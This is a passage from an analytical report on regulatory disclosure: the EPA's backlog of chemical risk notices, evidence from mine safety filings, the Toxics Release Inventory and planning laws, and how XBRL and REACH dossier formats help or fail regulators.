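Outsiders could then read new notices fairly quickly, but many were still waiting for EPA staff to review them. In October 2025 the EPA (2025) announced that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 notices, which it said had been growing for four years. A team had reviewed them all, flagged 920 as "high interest" and sent those to the relevant parts of the agency.

The EPA also changed how it handles new notices. Staff now sort them into categories, such as PFAS, pesticides and chemicals made in large volumes. About 65 contacts across the agency get notifications, and an automated system sends weekly emails about notices that may be relevant to their work. If staff flag new notices at the same rate as those in the backlog, they will flag about 170 a year, or three a week, which is few enough for people to read.

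These are the EPA's own figures, and no outside auditor appears to have checked them. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Tackles Early Warning Alert System for Hazardous Chemicals* (2025) reported the clearance from the announcement and the agency's answers to questions. The EPA hasn't said how long the team spent on each notice. At its usual estimate of 7.1 hours each, 3,000 notices would take about 11 people a full year, so the team may have sorted them more quickly. "High interest" seems to mean that a notice is relevant to somebody's work, not that the chemical is dangerous. The EPA could show success better by publishing how many of the 920 notices changed an assessment or led to a restriction.

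Automatic routing should help with failures like the one that seems to have happened with GenX, where the right people weren't searching the database that held the information. It works best for chemicals that staff already know to worry about, and the next dangerous chemical may not fit any of today's categories. A notice about a PFAS compound now goes to people who work on PFAS, but when DuPont sent its first notice about GenX in 2006, staff would have needed to recognise why a little-known chemical mattered.

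In 2026, just after clearing a backlog of several years, the EPA said that it reviews all incoming notices "shortly after receipt". That may be true now, but it can't have been true throughout the years when the backlog built up. The agency plans to bring back a modernised version of the annual check it ran until 2016, and is considering publishing summaries.

The EPA has also promised clearer guidance for companies, with a draft due in 2026. The manufacturer 3M complained that the current guidance is ambiguous and spread over many documents, parts of which the EPA has withdrawn, restored or changed. Bloomberg Law's *EPA to Revise Guidance on Chemical Risk Reports Companies Submit* (2026) reports that lawyers also found the guidance ambiguous. Clearer thresholds could reduce useless notices, but the EPA doesn't currently plan to make the guidance binding.

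### Budget, software, priorities or industry pressure

People inside and outside the EPA have blamed its handling of notices on a lack of money, bad software, the wrong priorities and pressure from industry. Some of these explanations fit the halt in publication better than they fit the backlog of unreviewed notices.

The EPA blamed the halt on a lack of resources. One employee had posted all the notices by hand and retired in December 2018. The agency did lack resources more broadly. GAO found in 2023 that it had missed nearly all of its later deadlines for its first ten reviews of existing chemicals under a revised version of the Act. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) repeated the finding that the EPA typically met the 90-day limit for reviewing a new chemical less than 10% of the time. But the EPA now puts the cost of handling all the notices at about $500,000 a year, which is so little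 that a general lack of money doesn't explain why it chose to drop this work in particular.

The EPA's funding may shrink. The agency was falling further behind its legal deadlines in mid-2026, according to the National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). Its authority to collect fees from chemical companies was about to expire, and Congress was considering cutting its budget. Meanwhile, the number of notices the EPA expects each year has risen from 343 to 552.

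The EPA's software made the problem worse, but it can't explain why the agency stopped posting notices in January 2019, because staff had posted 569 by hand in 2018. A better search tool would have helped risk assessors to find notices, and automated publication let the EPA post thousands in 2022. Technical faults can also stop a notice from reaching the agency. 3M reported that several of its electronic submissions had failed to arrive, and that the sender can't always tell when this happens. Congress has given the EPA $17 million to modernise its systems.

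The EPA's priorities better explain why it stopped posting the notices. The agency said that after the employee retired, colleagues who might have taken over were busy publishing documents about new chemicals, because the agency's head had promised a senator that it would publish them. The Intercept reported that some staff who had worked on the notices moved to the "pizza tracker", the agency's nickname for an online tool that lets companies follow their products through the approval process. The EPA admitted that it had prioritized the tracker and that resources for posting notices "were reduced and eventually stopped", but denied that it had specifically moved money from the notices to the tracker. Robert Sussman, a former political appointee at the EPA, told Crunden that the real issue was what the agency's leaders considered important.

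The law also pushes EPA staff to put new chemicals ahead of risk notices. They have 90 days to review a new chemical, and, unlike with a risk notice, a company is waiting for them to finish so it can sell the product. SEC staff faced a similar choice in the 1990s, when they gave share offerings priority over Enron's annual reports.

The argument that industry pressure led the EPA to stop publishing the notices rests mostly on motive. Companies used to claim routinely that a chemical's name was confidential, which made a published notice almost useless to outsiders. In 2010 the EPA began to challenge these claims, and the industry objected. Eve Gartner, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, told The Intercept it made sense that companies would have lobbied the Trump administration to stop publishing notices, and that the administration would have agreed. She cited no document or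 witness showing that this had happened, and the halt continued for a year under President Biden.

Companies' wish for secrecy also can't explain why the backlog of unreviewed notices kept growing after the EPA resumed publication in 2022, because slowing the agency down no longer kept most notices from the public. Industry may still have contributed indirectly by pressing for faster approvals that took up staff time.

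Officials' accounts should be read with some caution, because each administration blamed the other. In 2021 a spokesperson under Biden said the Trump administration had never asked Congress for enough money, and in 2025 the second Trump administration said the backlog had grown over the previous four years. Internal records of who decided to stop posting notices, and why, would be better evidence, and PEER also asked for those in its lawsuit.

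## Whether firms change when the regulator does not read

The EPA left thousands of chemical risk notices in a backlog for years, but the companies that sent them still had to decide which test results were serious and write them up. That work may have changed how some companies handled a chemical, even if no official read the notice. If so, a backlog is less wasteful than it seems, and a regulator with few reviewers may still have good reason to require reports.

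### Four ways an unread report could work

Suppose a law requires a boiler manufacturer to report each year on the valves that stuck during testing, but the safety agency never opens the reports. The manufacturer might still improve its valves, for four reasons.

Preparing a report may show managers a problem they had missed. For example, each factory may know about its own two or three stuck valves, and the person who compiles the figures may be the first to notice that one supplier made nearly all of them. This helps only if the company had not already compiled the figures, the finding reaches someone who can act on it, and the company would rather fix the valves than keep quiet. It works just as well when the report is confidential, because the company learns from preparing it.

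Outside readers may also put pressure on a company. Customers can switch brands, investors can sell their shares, and journalists can write about the company with the worst record. For this to happen, the report has to be public, easy to compare with other companies' reports, and about something readers care about enough to punish the company for. Confidentiality removes nearly all of this pressure, though a little may remain if the company fears a leak. When the FDA kept reports of stapler malfunctions in an internal database, surgeons couldn't use them to avoid a faulty stapler.

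The company may also fear liability for a false statement. An executive who has to sign a report that only two valves stuck has a reason to check the number first. This only works if someone can later compare the statement with the facts, and if the statement is specific enough for a court to find it false. The company can still be liable if the report is confidential, though fewer people can then spot a lie. Fear of liability can also make reports worse, because a cautious lawyer may replace the number with a sentence about high standards, or send the agency far too much, as drug trial sponsors do.

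Finally, the company may not know that the agency never reads the reports. The SEC keeps some of its criteria for choosing filings secret, so a company can't be sure when staff will look at its accounts. For the reports to change its behavior, the company has to believe that an official might read them and that something unpleasant would follow. Confidentiality doesn't weaken this belief, but after ten years without a single question, the company will probably conclude that nobody is reading.

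Most disclosure laws could work in several of these ways at once, so researchers can more easily measure whether firms changed than explain why.

### Mine safety records that were already public

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks and financial markets. The section requires companies that file with the SEC and own American mines to include their safety records in their quarterly and annual reports. These records include serious citations (formal findings that a mine broke a safety rule), proposed fines and deaths. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, the company must also file a separate report within four business days.

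The filings contained almost nothing new. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, which inspects mines, had published citations and injuries on its website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. Few people visited the site, and outsiders who did would have struggled to work out which listed company owned which mine. If mines became safer, it was not because a regulator had learned something from the filings, since the mine inspectors already had the information and the SEC, which received the filings, doesn't regulate mine safety.

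*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) found that the law reduced both citations and injuries. The 2016 working paper version, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, covers 151 companies with an average of about 24 mines each. It compares their mines with mines whose owners don't file with the SEC, using data from 2002 to 2013. The citation analysis used 2,726 mines covered by the law and 23,533 others.

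The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at the other mines from the change at the covered ones:

effect = (covered mines after − before) − (other mines after − before)

If injuries fell from 10 to 7 at covered mines and from 10 to 8 at the others, the estimated effect of the law would be one injury prevented. Better equipment or a recession should affect both groups, so subtracting one drop from the other removes their effects.

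Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% at the covered mines relative to the others, and injuries by about 13%. Other versions of the statistical model gave 11% to 13% for citations and 12% to 16% for injuries. Christensen and colleagues counted only injuries that led to death, permanent disability or at least a week off work, because companies can hide minor ones more easily. Covered mines had about 1.45 of these injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers, so a 13% fall means roughly one fewer injury a year for every 530 workers.

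The fall in serious citations would have been weak evidence on its own, because an inspector who knows that a serious citation will appear in a company's accounts may write a milder one instead. But milder citations, which companies don't have to report, also fell. Fewer miners got hurt too, which inspectors' leniency can't explain.

The improvement seems to have cost money, which also suggests that the mines changed more than their paperwork. Covered coal mines produced about 7% less coal per hour of work relative to the others. If labour costs an eighth of revenue, as Christensen and colleagues assume, this would have raised costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

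Anger about the explosion could have put more pressure on listed companies than on private ones, with or without the new filings. To check this, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 mine safety law that followed similar disasters but applied to every mine. Listed and private companies responded similarly to that law, which makes the explanation less likely, though one earlier episode can't rule it out. They also found no sign that listed companies had begun selling more of their most dangerous mines to private owners.

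### Why the mine filings worked

Investors reacted to the urgent filings about imminent dangers. The table shows average changes in share prices relative to the market.

| Event | Days measured | Change in share price |
|---|---|---|
| Danger order on the website only, before the law | 5 | Close to zero |
| Danger order after the law, on the website and in a filing | 5 | −0.70% |
| All urgent filings | 2 | −0.41% |
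| Filings about coal mines | 2 | −0.77% |
| Filings about other mines | 2 | −0.14%, too small to distinguish from chance |
| First filing by a company that made several | 2 | −2.02% |
| Later filings by those companies | 2 | −0.55% |

For a company worth $10 billion, a 0.41% fall is $41 million, which could easily exceed the cost of repairing a mine. Mutual funds also cut their holdings in quarters with urgent filings, especially funds that advertise socially responsible investment. Some of these results, including the 0.41% average and the difference between first and later filings, are statistically significant only at the 10% level, a lenient threshold that chance alone would meet one time in ten.

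Share prices probably don't fully explain why companies changed. About three quarters of them never made an urgent filing, so share prices could have influenced them only through the threat of a fall. Christensen and colleagues suggest that managers may also have felt ashamed, or paid more attention because they had to certify the safety record every quarter along with the accounts. Certification could matter because it forces managers to look at the record or because they fear liability for errors in it. The study can't separate these explanations from investor pressure.

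The result also depended on inspectors, who visited surface mines at least twice a year and underground mines at least four times. Companies had to copy the inspectors' findings into their reports. A company that writes its own account can exaggerate its safety much more easily. So the study is stronger evidence for repeating a regulator's findings to a new audience than for asking companies to assess themselves.

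### Laws that require a plan

Some laws ask companies to assess themselves and let them decide what to change. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes the same approach in Responsible Care, a programme run by the American chemical industry's trade association. Managers must assess the risk of accidents, write an emergency plan, train their staff and explain the risks to people nearby. The programme doesn't prescribe equipment or set a safety level that plants must reach, so whatever it achieves has to come largely from managers doing this work.

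In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws of this type for toxic chemicals. Each plant had to review its production processes and set its own goals and procedures for reducing risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants under these laws with other plants, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants under the laws cut the total weight of toxic chemicals they released by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at the source, for instance by using less of a chemical.

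This is the best evidence here that preparing a document can change a firm, because the laws required plants to look for improvements without specifying which to make. But officials may have read some of the plans, and plants may have expected officials to read them. States that adopted planning laws could also have become stricter in other ways around the same time.

The pollution data are also a problem because they came from the plants' own reports to the EPA. A plant that reviews its processes may discover releases it had never counted, so its reported pollution could rise while its actual pollution falls. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a Brandeis University working paper on similar state programmes, notes that closer monitoring can push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Bennear also examined whether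 plants under planning laws reported fewer chemicals, since a plant could make its total look smaller by leaving one out.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

Bennear's data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, the best-known American attempt to reduce pollution through publicity. Congress created it as part of a 1986 law on chemical emergencies. Since the late 1980s, manufacturing plants have had to tell the EPA each year how much of each listed chemical they release into air, water and land, and the EPA publishes the figures. Anyone can use them to rank the factories in a town, whereas few people can interpret the study described in a risk notice.

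Fung and O'Rourke write in *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up* that reported releases of the listed chemicals fell by 45% between 1988 and 1995. They credit the public for the fall, and call the system "populist maximin regulation" because public pressure concentrates on the worst polluters. This can happen without the EPA reading each report, as long as it publishes the figures in a form that lets campaigners find the worst plants.

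The 45% fall is much larger than anything in the mine study, but the evidence that disclosure caused it is weaker. The inventory covered all the major manufacturing industries, so there was no obvious group of similar plants that didn't have to report to compare them with. The EPA was also running voluntary programmes to cut toxic releases in the same period, so some of the fall would probably have happened without the inventory.

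Some of the reported 45% drop may not have happened. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations that EPA monitors measured. When plants reported large drops, the monitors did not always show similar ones. Monitors also pick up chemicals from sources outside the inventory, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a plant misreported, but it does make the 45% figure a poor estimate of how much cleaner the air became.

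Their other test looked at the first digits of the numbers. In many large sets of naturally varying quantities, low first digits are more common than high ones. Under a pattern called Benford's law, the share of numbers that begin with the digit *d* is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30% of the numbers should therefore start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Numbers that people invent or guess tend not to follow this pattern. The measured concentrations roughly followed it, but the plants' own figures for lead and nitric acid didn't. De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were probably reporting inaccurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals. The test can't distinguish deliberate lies from careless rounding.

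Reports of lead emissions seem to have later become more accurate. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, applied the same kind of digit test and called the improvement a puzzle.

If outsiders judge a plant by a number that nobody checks, the plant can cut pollution or change how it estimates the number, and changing the estimate is often cheaper. Liability does little to prevent this, because a prosecutor would struggle to show that an optimistic estimate was dishonest. Readers could catch more of these changes if they had independent measurements, as they did for the mines.

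### Extra inspections in India

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in India in which researchers worked with an environmental regulator to double the inspection rate for one group of industrial plants. The regulator normally chose which plants to visit, but it had to assign the extra inspections at random. The plants in that group complied with pollution limits only slightly more than the others.

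Duflo and colleagues think the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. Those inspections found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's usual ones did, because the regulator already targeted the plants it suspected. Half of all plants received less than one visit a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. Using a model of the regulator's choices, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections the regulator chose would reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

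Weak penalties can produce a similar result, as a simple calculation shows. A firm that weighs only money will compare the cost of fixing a problem with

chance of reading × chance of noticing × chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

In this invented example, an agency reads 10% of reports, notices half of the problems in those it reads, and penalises one in ten of the firms it catches. Repairing a problem costs a firm $50,000. If the penalty is $1 million, a firm that leaves its problem unrepaired expects to lose $5,000. Doubling the agency's reading raises the expected loss to $10,000, still far too little to justify the repair. The agency could raise it to $50,000 by reading every report, or by penalising every firm it catches without reading any more than it does now.

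Firms can't observe these chances directly, so they have to judge them from what the regulator has done before. In a study of pollution fines, Shimshack and Ward (2005) treat this as the regulator's reputation. On that view, fining one company may do more to keep others careful than many reports that officials read and file.

The Indian inspectors visited plants, so applying the result to documents is an inference. If it does apply, an agency that knows roughly who the worst offenders are gains little by sampling reports at random just to keep firms unsure whether theirs will be read. But the Indian regulator's information on pollution was poor, and Duflo and colleagues estimate that better monitoring would have reduced emissions. An agency that receives self-assessments from firms and never checks them would probably know even less about whom to target. It would also need a few random checks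 to find out whether its targeting works.

### The case against mandated disclosure

Two American law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, think governments should mostly give up on disclosure. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they reviewed research on whether disclosure informs people and improves their decisions, and concluded that it generally does neither. They blame the politics behind disclosure laws and the incentives of the firms that write the documents, but above all the limits on what readers can use. When their book came out, Ben-Shahar wrote in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

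Ben-Shahar and Schneider think disclosure does harm partly because it can replace stronger rules. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), they urge policymakers to decide which problems really need regulation and then look for something that would help. The mine law complicates both sides' arguments. It worked, but Congress chose it when it could have paid for more inspections or raised fines. If those measures would have cut injuries by more than 13%, miners may have lost out because lawmakers settled for disclosure.

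*Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, argues that the two professors overreach because they ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work. The subtitle of *TMI?*, Bubb's review of their book, is more cautious, saying that the best design for disclosure is still to be determined.

The two professors are mainly concerned with ordinary people facing a decision, such as whether to accept a website's terms. They give strong evidence that such people will not read long documents. That evidence is much less relevant to mine filings, whose readers included professional fund managers, and almost irrelevant to planning laws, which can work without any reader. However, an official with 10,000 reports to read is in a similar position to a consumer with 50 pages of terms, so the professors' doubts about readers also apply to overloaded regulators.

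Other disclosures may not work as well as the mine filings. Another section of the Dodd-Frank Act requires listed companies to report on minerals linked to the war in Congo. In *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains*, Maciá (2023) examined how consumers and investors responded to these reports, and noted that few studies had tested whether supply chain disclosures put pressure on companies. A mining company knows how many citations each of its mines received, but a phone manufacturer may not know which mine its tin came from, in which case it can't tell investors and they can't punish it for using that mine.

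### Which firms and which harms

The strongest evidence is for pressure from outside readers, but that pressure doesn't always come from investors. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel studied how thousands of plants responded when the EPA added chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory. Plants improved faster if they were small, close to their company's headquarters or owned by a private firm. Private firms have no share price to protect, so they must have had another reason to improve. Executives who live near a plant may care more about what the neighbours think, or may find it easier to make changes there.

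This doesn't contradict the mine study, which found that listed companies improved when only they had to make the mine filings. Both listed and private companies had to report to the inventory, and the private ones improved faster.

Doshi and colleagues also found that large firms reduced their overall emissions but didn't significantly reduce the particularly harmful ones. One possible reason is that total weight is the easiest figure for outsiders to compare. A plant can cut its total by eliminating a tonne of a mild solvent while still releasing a few kilograms of something far more poisonous. A disclosure rule that relies on outside readers therefore has to measure the harm it is meant to reduce, because firms tend to improve whatever is measured.

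The planning laws are the most relevant evidence for confidential reports, but they cover a kind of harm that companies have an unusually strong reason to reduce. Companies pay for the chemicals they waste, so a manager who discovers a leak may save money by fixing it. A manager has much less reason to act on a danger that is expensive to fix and mostly threatens other people. Liability could provide a reason, but none of these studies measures its effect separately. The Indian experiment suggests that a greater chance of inspection does little by itself.

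All the measured effects also concern harms frequent enough to count, such as injuries, citations and tonnes of chemicals. Rare disasters are much harder to study. Christensen and colleagues cite a count of five mining disasters in the United States between 2000 and 2014, far too few to show whether the law passed after Upper Big Branch has made another explosion of that size less likely.

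## Standard formats for bank reports, company accounts and chemical dossiers

Campaigners could rank American factories by pollution because every plant had to report the same quantities on the same form. Many regulators now also require a machine-readable format, a fixed structure with labelled fields that software can check, search and compare without a person reading the text. American banks, listed companies, European chemical makers and cloud computing providers file some of their disclosures this way. Bank regulators say standard formats saved them a good deal of work, but the formats didn't stop chemical companies from filing dossiers without adequate safety data.

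### The same report as text and as fields

Suppose a company that makes gas boilers sends its safety agency this letter:

> In March, several of our redesigned valves stuck during endurance tests at high temperature. We have raised the matter with the supplier and expect no risk to customers in normal use.

The agency could instead have the company fill in a form:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Valve model | V4 |
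| Supplier number | 1187 |
| Valves tested | 50 |
| Valves that stuck | 6 |
| Lowest water temperature at which a valve stuck | 78°C |
| Highest water temperature in normal use | 80°C |
| Risk to customers in normal use | None |
| Reason for the risk rating | Supplier is investigating |

If one company writes to a regulator that its valves "stuck" and another writes that its valves "jammed", a software search for "stuck" will miss the second letter. An AI model could match the two words, but it couldn't work out how many valves failed if a company left the number out.

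The company can't leave the number out, because the software won't accept an empty field. The form also defines its terms. If a stuck valve is one that takes more than two seconds to close, six failures at one company mean the same as six at another. Software can reject an entry of 60 stuck valves out of 50, calculate that 12% of these valves failed and compare that rate with the rates for other models. It can list every report about supplier 1187, whichever company sent it. It can also flag the risk rating, because a valve that sticks at 78°C can stick in normal use.

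An engineer still has to judge how dangerous the reported failures are. The form doesn't show whether the company reported every failure it saw, and a clear report doesn't give the agency the power to order a recall. A standard format therefore mostly helps an agency receive, log and link reports, and saves some reading time.

The form also depends on its designer knowing that heat matters. Without the temperature fields, the company could have filled in every box correctly and never mentioned heat, which the vague letter did mention. The FDA's summary reports on device malfunctions had a similar limit, because they had no room to describe a new fault.

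### Bank reports

American banks report their assets, debts and income to federal regulators every quarter in the Call Report. In 2005 about 8,200 banks filed it, and the data included some 2,600 variables. Banks had sent the reports electronically since 1998, but staff at the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) checked for mistakes only after a report arrived. They then contacted the bank and entered the corrections or explanations.

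Starting with the reports for the third quarter of 2005, the regulators switched to XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), which attaches a standard tag to each figure. They also moved the checks to the banks' own software, which tested each report against the regulators' rules. For example, a bank that reports income from credit cards should also report credit card loans among its assets. A bank couldn't send its report until it had corrected or explained each problem.

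| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Data that met the accuracy rules on arrival | 66% | 95% |
| Data that added up correctly | 70% | 100% |
| Banks handled by each analyst | 450 to 500 | 550 to 600 |
| Days from the end of the quarter until analysts finished | 48 | 41 |

The regulators produced these figures themselves. They appear in *Improved Business Process Through XBRL* (2006), a paper by the regulators' joint council, the FFIEC, that urges other organisations to adopt the format. American Banker's *FDIC Says XBRL-Only Format Is Good Fit for Call Reports* gives roughly consistent numbers, reporting that 90% of reports were clean four weeks after the quarter ended and that the number of problematic ones fell from 3,300 to 820.

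Some of the improvement comes from how the regulators measured it. All the data added up because the software blocked any report that didn't. The new system also let banks attach notes to unusual figures, which the old one didn't, and a report with an unusual figure met the rules if the bank explained it. The rise from 66% to 95% therefore partly reflects better explanations rather than fewer unusual figures. Analysts still benefited, because they no longer had to ask for the explanations. But the regulators introduced the tags and the earlier checks together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Earlier checks on the old files might have produced much of the same improvement.

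The claims about speed are less reliable. The FFIEC paper says data used to arrive weeks after the end of the quarter and began arriving within a day under the new system, but this compares the first bank to file with the usual one. A government case study, the Federal Enterprise Architecture Program Management Office's *Transforming Data Collection with Enterprise Architecture*, says analysts used to get data up to 30 days after a bank filed it and could now get it as early as the same day. The regulators' own paper puts the old delay at several days. The fall from 48 days to 41 is a fairer measure because it covers the whole process.

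The case study also puts the savings on FDIC analysts at more than $500,000 a year but doesn't give the cost of building the system. In Route Fifty's *Take it to the bank* (2006), officials acknowledged start-up costs. All the banks had to switch to the new system on the same date because the regulators didn't want to make them report twice for one quarter. The regulators prepared backup plans in case a serious fault left them without usable data on any of the banks.

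The checks test whether a bank's figures agree with each other, so a bank that uses the same inflated values for its bad loans throughout its report will pass them all. Examiners have to look at the loans themselves to detect the overvaluation.

Bank data was also unusually easy to standardize, because regulators had collected Call Reports since at least 1959 and already agreed with banks on what most of the items meant. But a form that software can process easily may keep growing, because each new field takes the regulator little effort to check. The ABA, a trade association for American banks, has urged regulators to review every item and drop those that don't help them judge a bank's safety. It also says that submission remains largely manual. Banks obviously benefit from shorter forms, but they are well placed to know how much work the form takes.

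### How regulators use tagged company accounts

The SEC began requiring XBRL tags in listed companies' accounts in 2009, starting with the largest companies. At first, a company filed its ordinary report and a separate tagged copy, and the two could disagree. A 2018 rule replaced them with a single document in a format called Inline XBRL, which both people and software can read.

SEC staff use the tags to compare companies, follow changes in the notes to a company's accounts and find figures that may indicate high risk, according to the SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026). The tags also let the filing system check many companies' fee calculations before submission, whereas staff used to check them by hand afterwards. Software is well suited to this task because the correct fee can be calculated from the figures in the form.

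The evidence that tags help the SEC catch misconduct is thin. The SEC's report must summarise enforcement actions that resulted from machine-readable data, and it lists one action from 2023 and charges against four companies in 2024 over their cybersecurity disclosures. The SEC says violations like these would have been much harder to detect and pursue without the data. But it describes staff using the data during investigations, which doesn't show that the data first led them to the companies.

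Tags may have more effect on routine reviews. In a master's thesis at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, *Do Machine-Readable Disclosures Facilitate Regulatory Scrutiny?*, Xu (2024) studied the switch to Inline XBRL. The largest companies had to switch in June 2019 and the others one or two years later, so Xu compared the two groups from a year before June 2019 to a year after, using 19,904 quarterly observations. After the switch, the largest companies' likelihood of getting a comment letter rose relative to the others'. Staff also raised more topics in each letter and sent the first one sooner.

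The effect was stronger for companies whose financial year ends in December and for those assigned to the SEC offices with the most companies to review. If the format saves time, it should help most where staff are busiest. Gunny and Hermis had earlier found that companies with a December year-end were slightly less likely to get a letter, so the format may have partly offset the pressure of the busy season.

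The size of the effect is unclear. Xu reports that the probability of a letter rose by 52%. Letters followed about 2.5% of the quarterly observations, so this would mean a rise to about 3.8%. But the coefficient in the statistical model is 1.074, which implies that the effect multiplied the odds of a letter by e^1.074, or about 2.9. That would raise a 2.5% chance to about 7%.

Some of the extra letters may also have been about the tags, because SEC staff write to companies that tag their accounts badly. Tagging errors probably don't explain the whole increase, since staff also raised more accounting topics. The largest companies may also have drawn more attention that year for other reasons, and the study's final months fell early in the Covid pandemic. It's reasonable to think the format helped reviewers, but one thesis isn't enough to establish by how much.

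Tax authorities also read company accounts. *Information processing costs and corporate tax avoidance* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2021) found that companies avoided less tax after they had to tag their accounts. The drop was smaller among companies that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) already watched closely. This fits the idea that tags made the other companies easier for the IRS to examine, so their managers became more careful. *IRS Attention* adds some support, because it found that earlier changes in SEC disclosure rules altered how the IRS gathers public information about companies.

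But the tax study has no direct evidence of IRS staff using the tags. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Information Processing Costs and Corporate Tax Aggressiveness* (2016), a summary of an earlier version, attributes the change to easier detection by investors as well as regulators and reports a larger effect at companies that outsiders monitored weakly. Investors and the IRS got the tagged data at the same time, so their effects are difficult to separate.

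### Investors, errors and home-made tags

The evidence on investors is more mixed. The SEC cites many studies in which tags narrowed the information gap between well-informed investors and others, or made share prices better reflect facts about each company. It also cites some with contrary findings. In the first year of the 2009 rule, the gap between buying and selling prices widened around the annual reports of companies that had to use tags, which suggests that investors were more worried about trading with someone better informed. Large investors may have been able to use the new data sooner than small ones. The effect later seems to have faded somewhat.

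Professional data companies may gain less from standard formats than regulators expect. *Does XBRL help improve data processing efficiency?* measured how long figures from annual reports took to reach their final form in Compustat, a commercial database, and found that XBRL tags made no significant difference.

A tag can also be wrong when the figure in the text is right. If a company tags revenue of $4.2 million as billions, a reader won't notice, but software that ranks companies by revenue will put it near the top. Free software can catch some mistakes before a company files, such as a negative value for something that can't be negative. A plausible figure with the wrong label is much harder to catch. In 2023 the SEC published a sample letter with comments its staff might send companies about their tags.

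The SEC lets companies create their own tags when no standard one fits. A company that sells satellite launches might invent a tag for deposits on future launches, and its main competitor might invent a different one. Both tags may be accurate, but software won't match them, so it won't compare the two companies' deposits. If the SEC banned custom tags, companies would have to put unusual items under standard tags that don't quite fit, and the data would look more comparable than it is. SEC staff have software that finds custom tags, and they have published analyses of these tags.

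The companies pay for most of this work. A 2018 survey cited by the SEC, covering 1,032 smaller companies, found that the median cost of having an outside firm do all the tagging was $2,500 a year. A survey of 139 companies, most listed on Nasdaq, found a median of $7,500 for each quarterly report. Costs had been falling as companies and their suppliers gained experience. The SEC still estimates that each tagged filing takes 53 hours of a company's own time, while a survey of 26 companies by XBRL US, which promotes the format, suggested 22 hours.

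These costs led to a dispute over whether small companies should have to use the format. In February 2016 the House of Representatives passed a bill to exempt companies with less than $250 million in annual revenue, roughly 60% of American public companies, for five years. Supporters said the costs outweighed the benefits for these companies. Opponents answered that the companies had already learned to use the format and that an exemption could make it harder for them to raise money. The White House threatened to veto the bill.

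The tax study focused on small companies, so if it is right, the case for exempting them is weaker. An exemption would also have removed the tags from companies that fewer analysts and journalists follow, where making accounts easier to read probably helps most.

### Chemical dossiers that were complete but inadequate

The European Union's REACH law (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) requires a company that makes or imports more than a tonne of a chemical a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The company sends a dossier in a standard electronic format with fields for each required kind of safety information, such as whether the chemical breaks down in the environment or affects reproduction. ECHA checks that every dossier is complete before registering the chemical, but this check doesn't cover the quality of the data.

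Germany's Environment Agency and Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) examined what was in the fields. They started with 1,814 dossiers from 2010 for chemicals that companies make or import in quantities over 1,000 tonnes a year, all of which had passed ECHA's completeness check. The Environment Agency reported that 58% failed at least one of the seven requirements examined, and 27% failed two or more. Another 42% were "complex", meaning the reviewers couldn't reach a firm conclusion on at least one requirement.

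In *REACH Compliance*, a report published by the German environment ministry (BMUV), only one dossier clearly met all the requirements. Companies often tested a different material from the one they had registered, or didn't follow the right test guideline. In both cases they had filled in the field, so software that only checks for empty fields would miss the fault.

Chemical dossiers show the limits of a standard format particularly well. REACH lets a company leave out a test if it gives a good reason, or use results from a similar chemical instead. This can spare many laboratory animals. A computer can confirm that the company gave a reason, but a toxicologist has to decide whether the two chemicals are similar enough. A company that wants to avoid an expensive test can pass the software check with a paragraph of justification, which takes an expert much longer to assess than a test result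 would.

A later part of the project reached a figure that sounds much better. German Environment Agency's *REACH Compliance* (2020) found that on average 24% of the entries it assessed failed, while 45% complied and 31% were complex. But this is a share of entries and the 58% was a share of dossiers. If a dossier has seven entries and each has an independent 12% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is

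1 − (1 − 0.12)⁷ ≈ 0.59

So a failure rate of about 12% per entry would be enough to produce the 58% in the first study, and the two results don't show that dossiers improved.

ECHA's experts can look more closely, but for years they only had to check 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band. BfR's *Data Availability in REACH Registrations*, from a 2015 workshop, noted that there were only enough resources to examine a small share in depth. In 2018 ECHA asked for more information in 211 of 286 evaluations, or 74%, according to Assent's *Report Finds Majority of REACH Registrations Missing Data*. ECHA tends to pick dossiers that it suspects have gaps, so the share of all dossiers that need more information is probably lower.

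In June 2019 the European Commission (2019) announced a plan to raise the minimum share of dossiers that the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) must check from 5% to 20%. ECHA would also screen all the dossiers submitted by the 2018 deadline and fully check at least 30% of the substances. By the end of 2023 ECHA had checked about 15,000 registrations, or 21% of the total (JD Supra, 2024).

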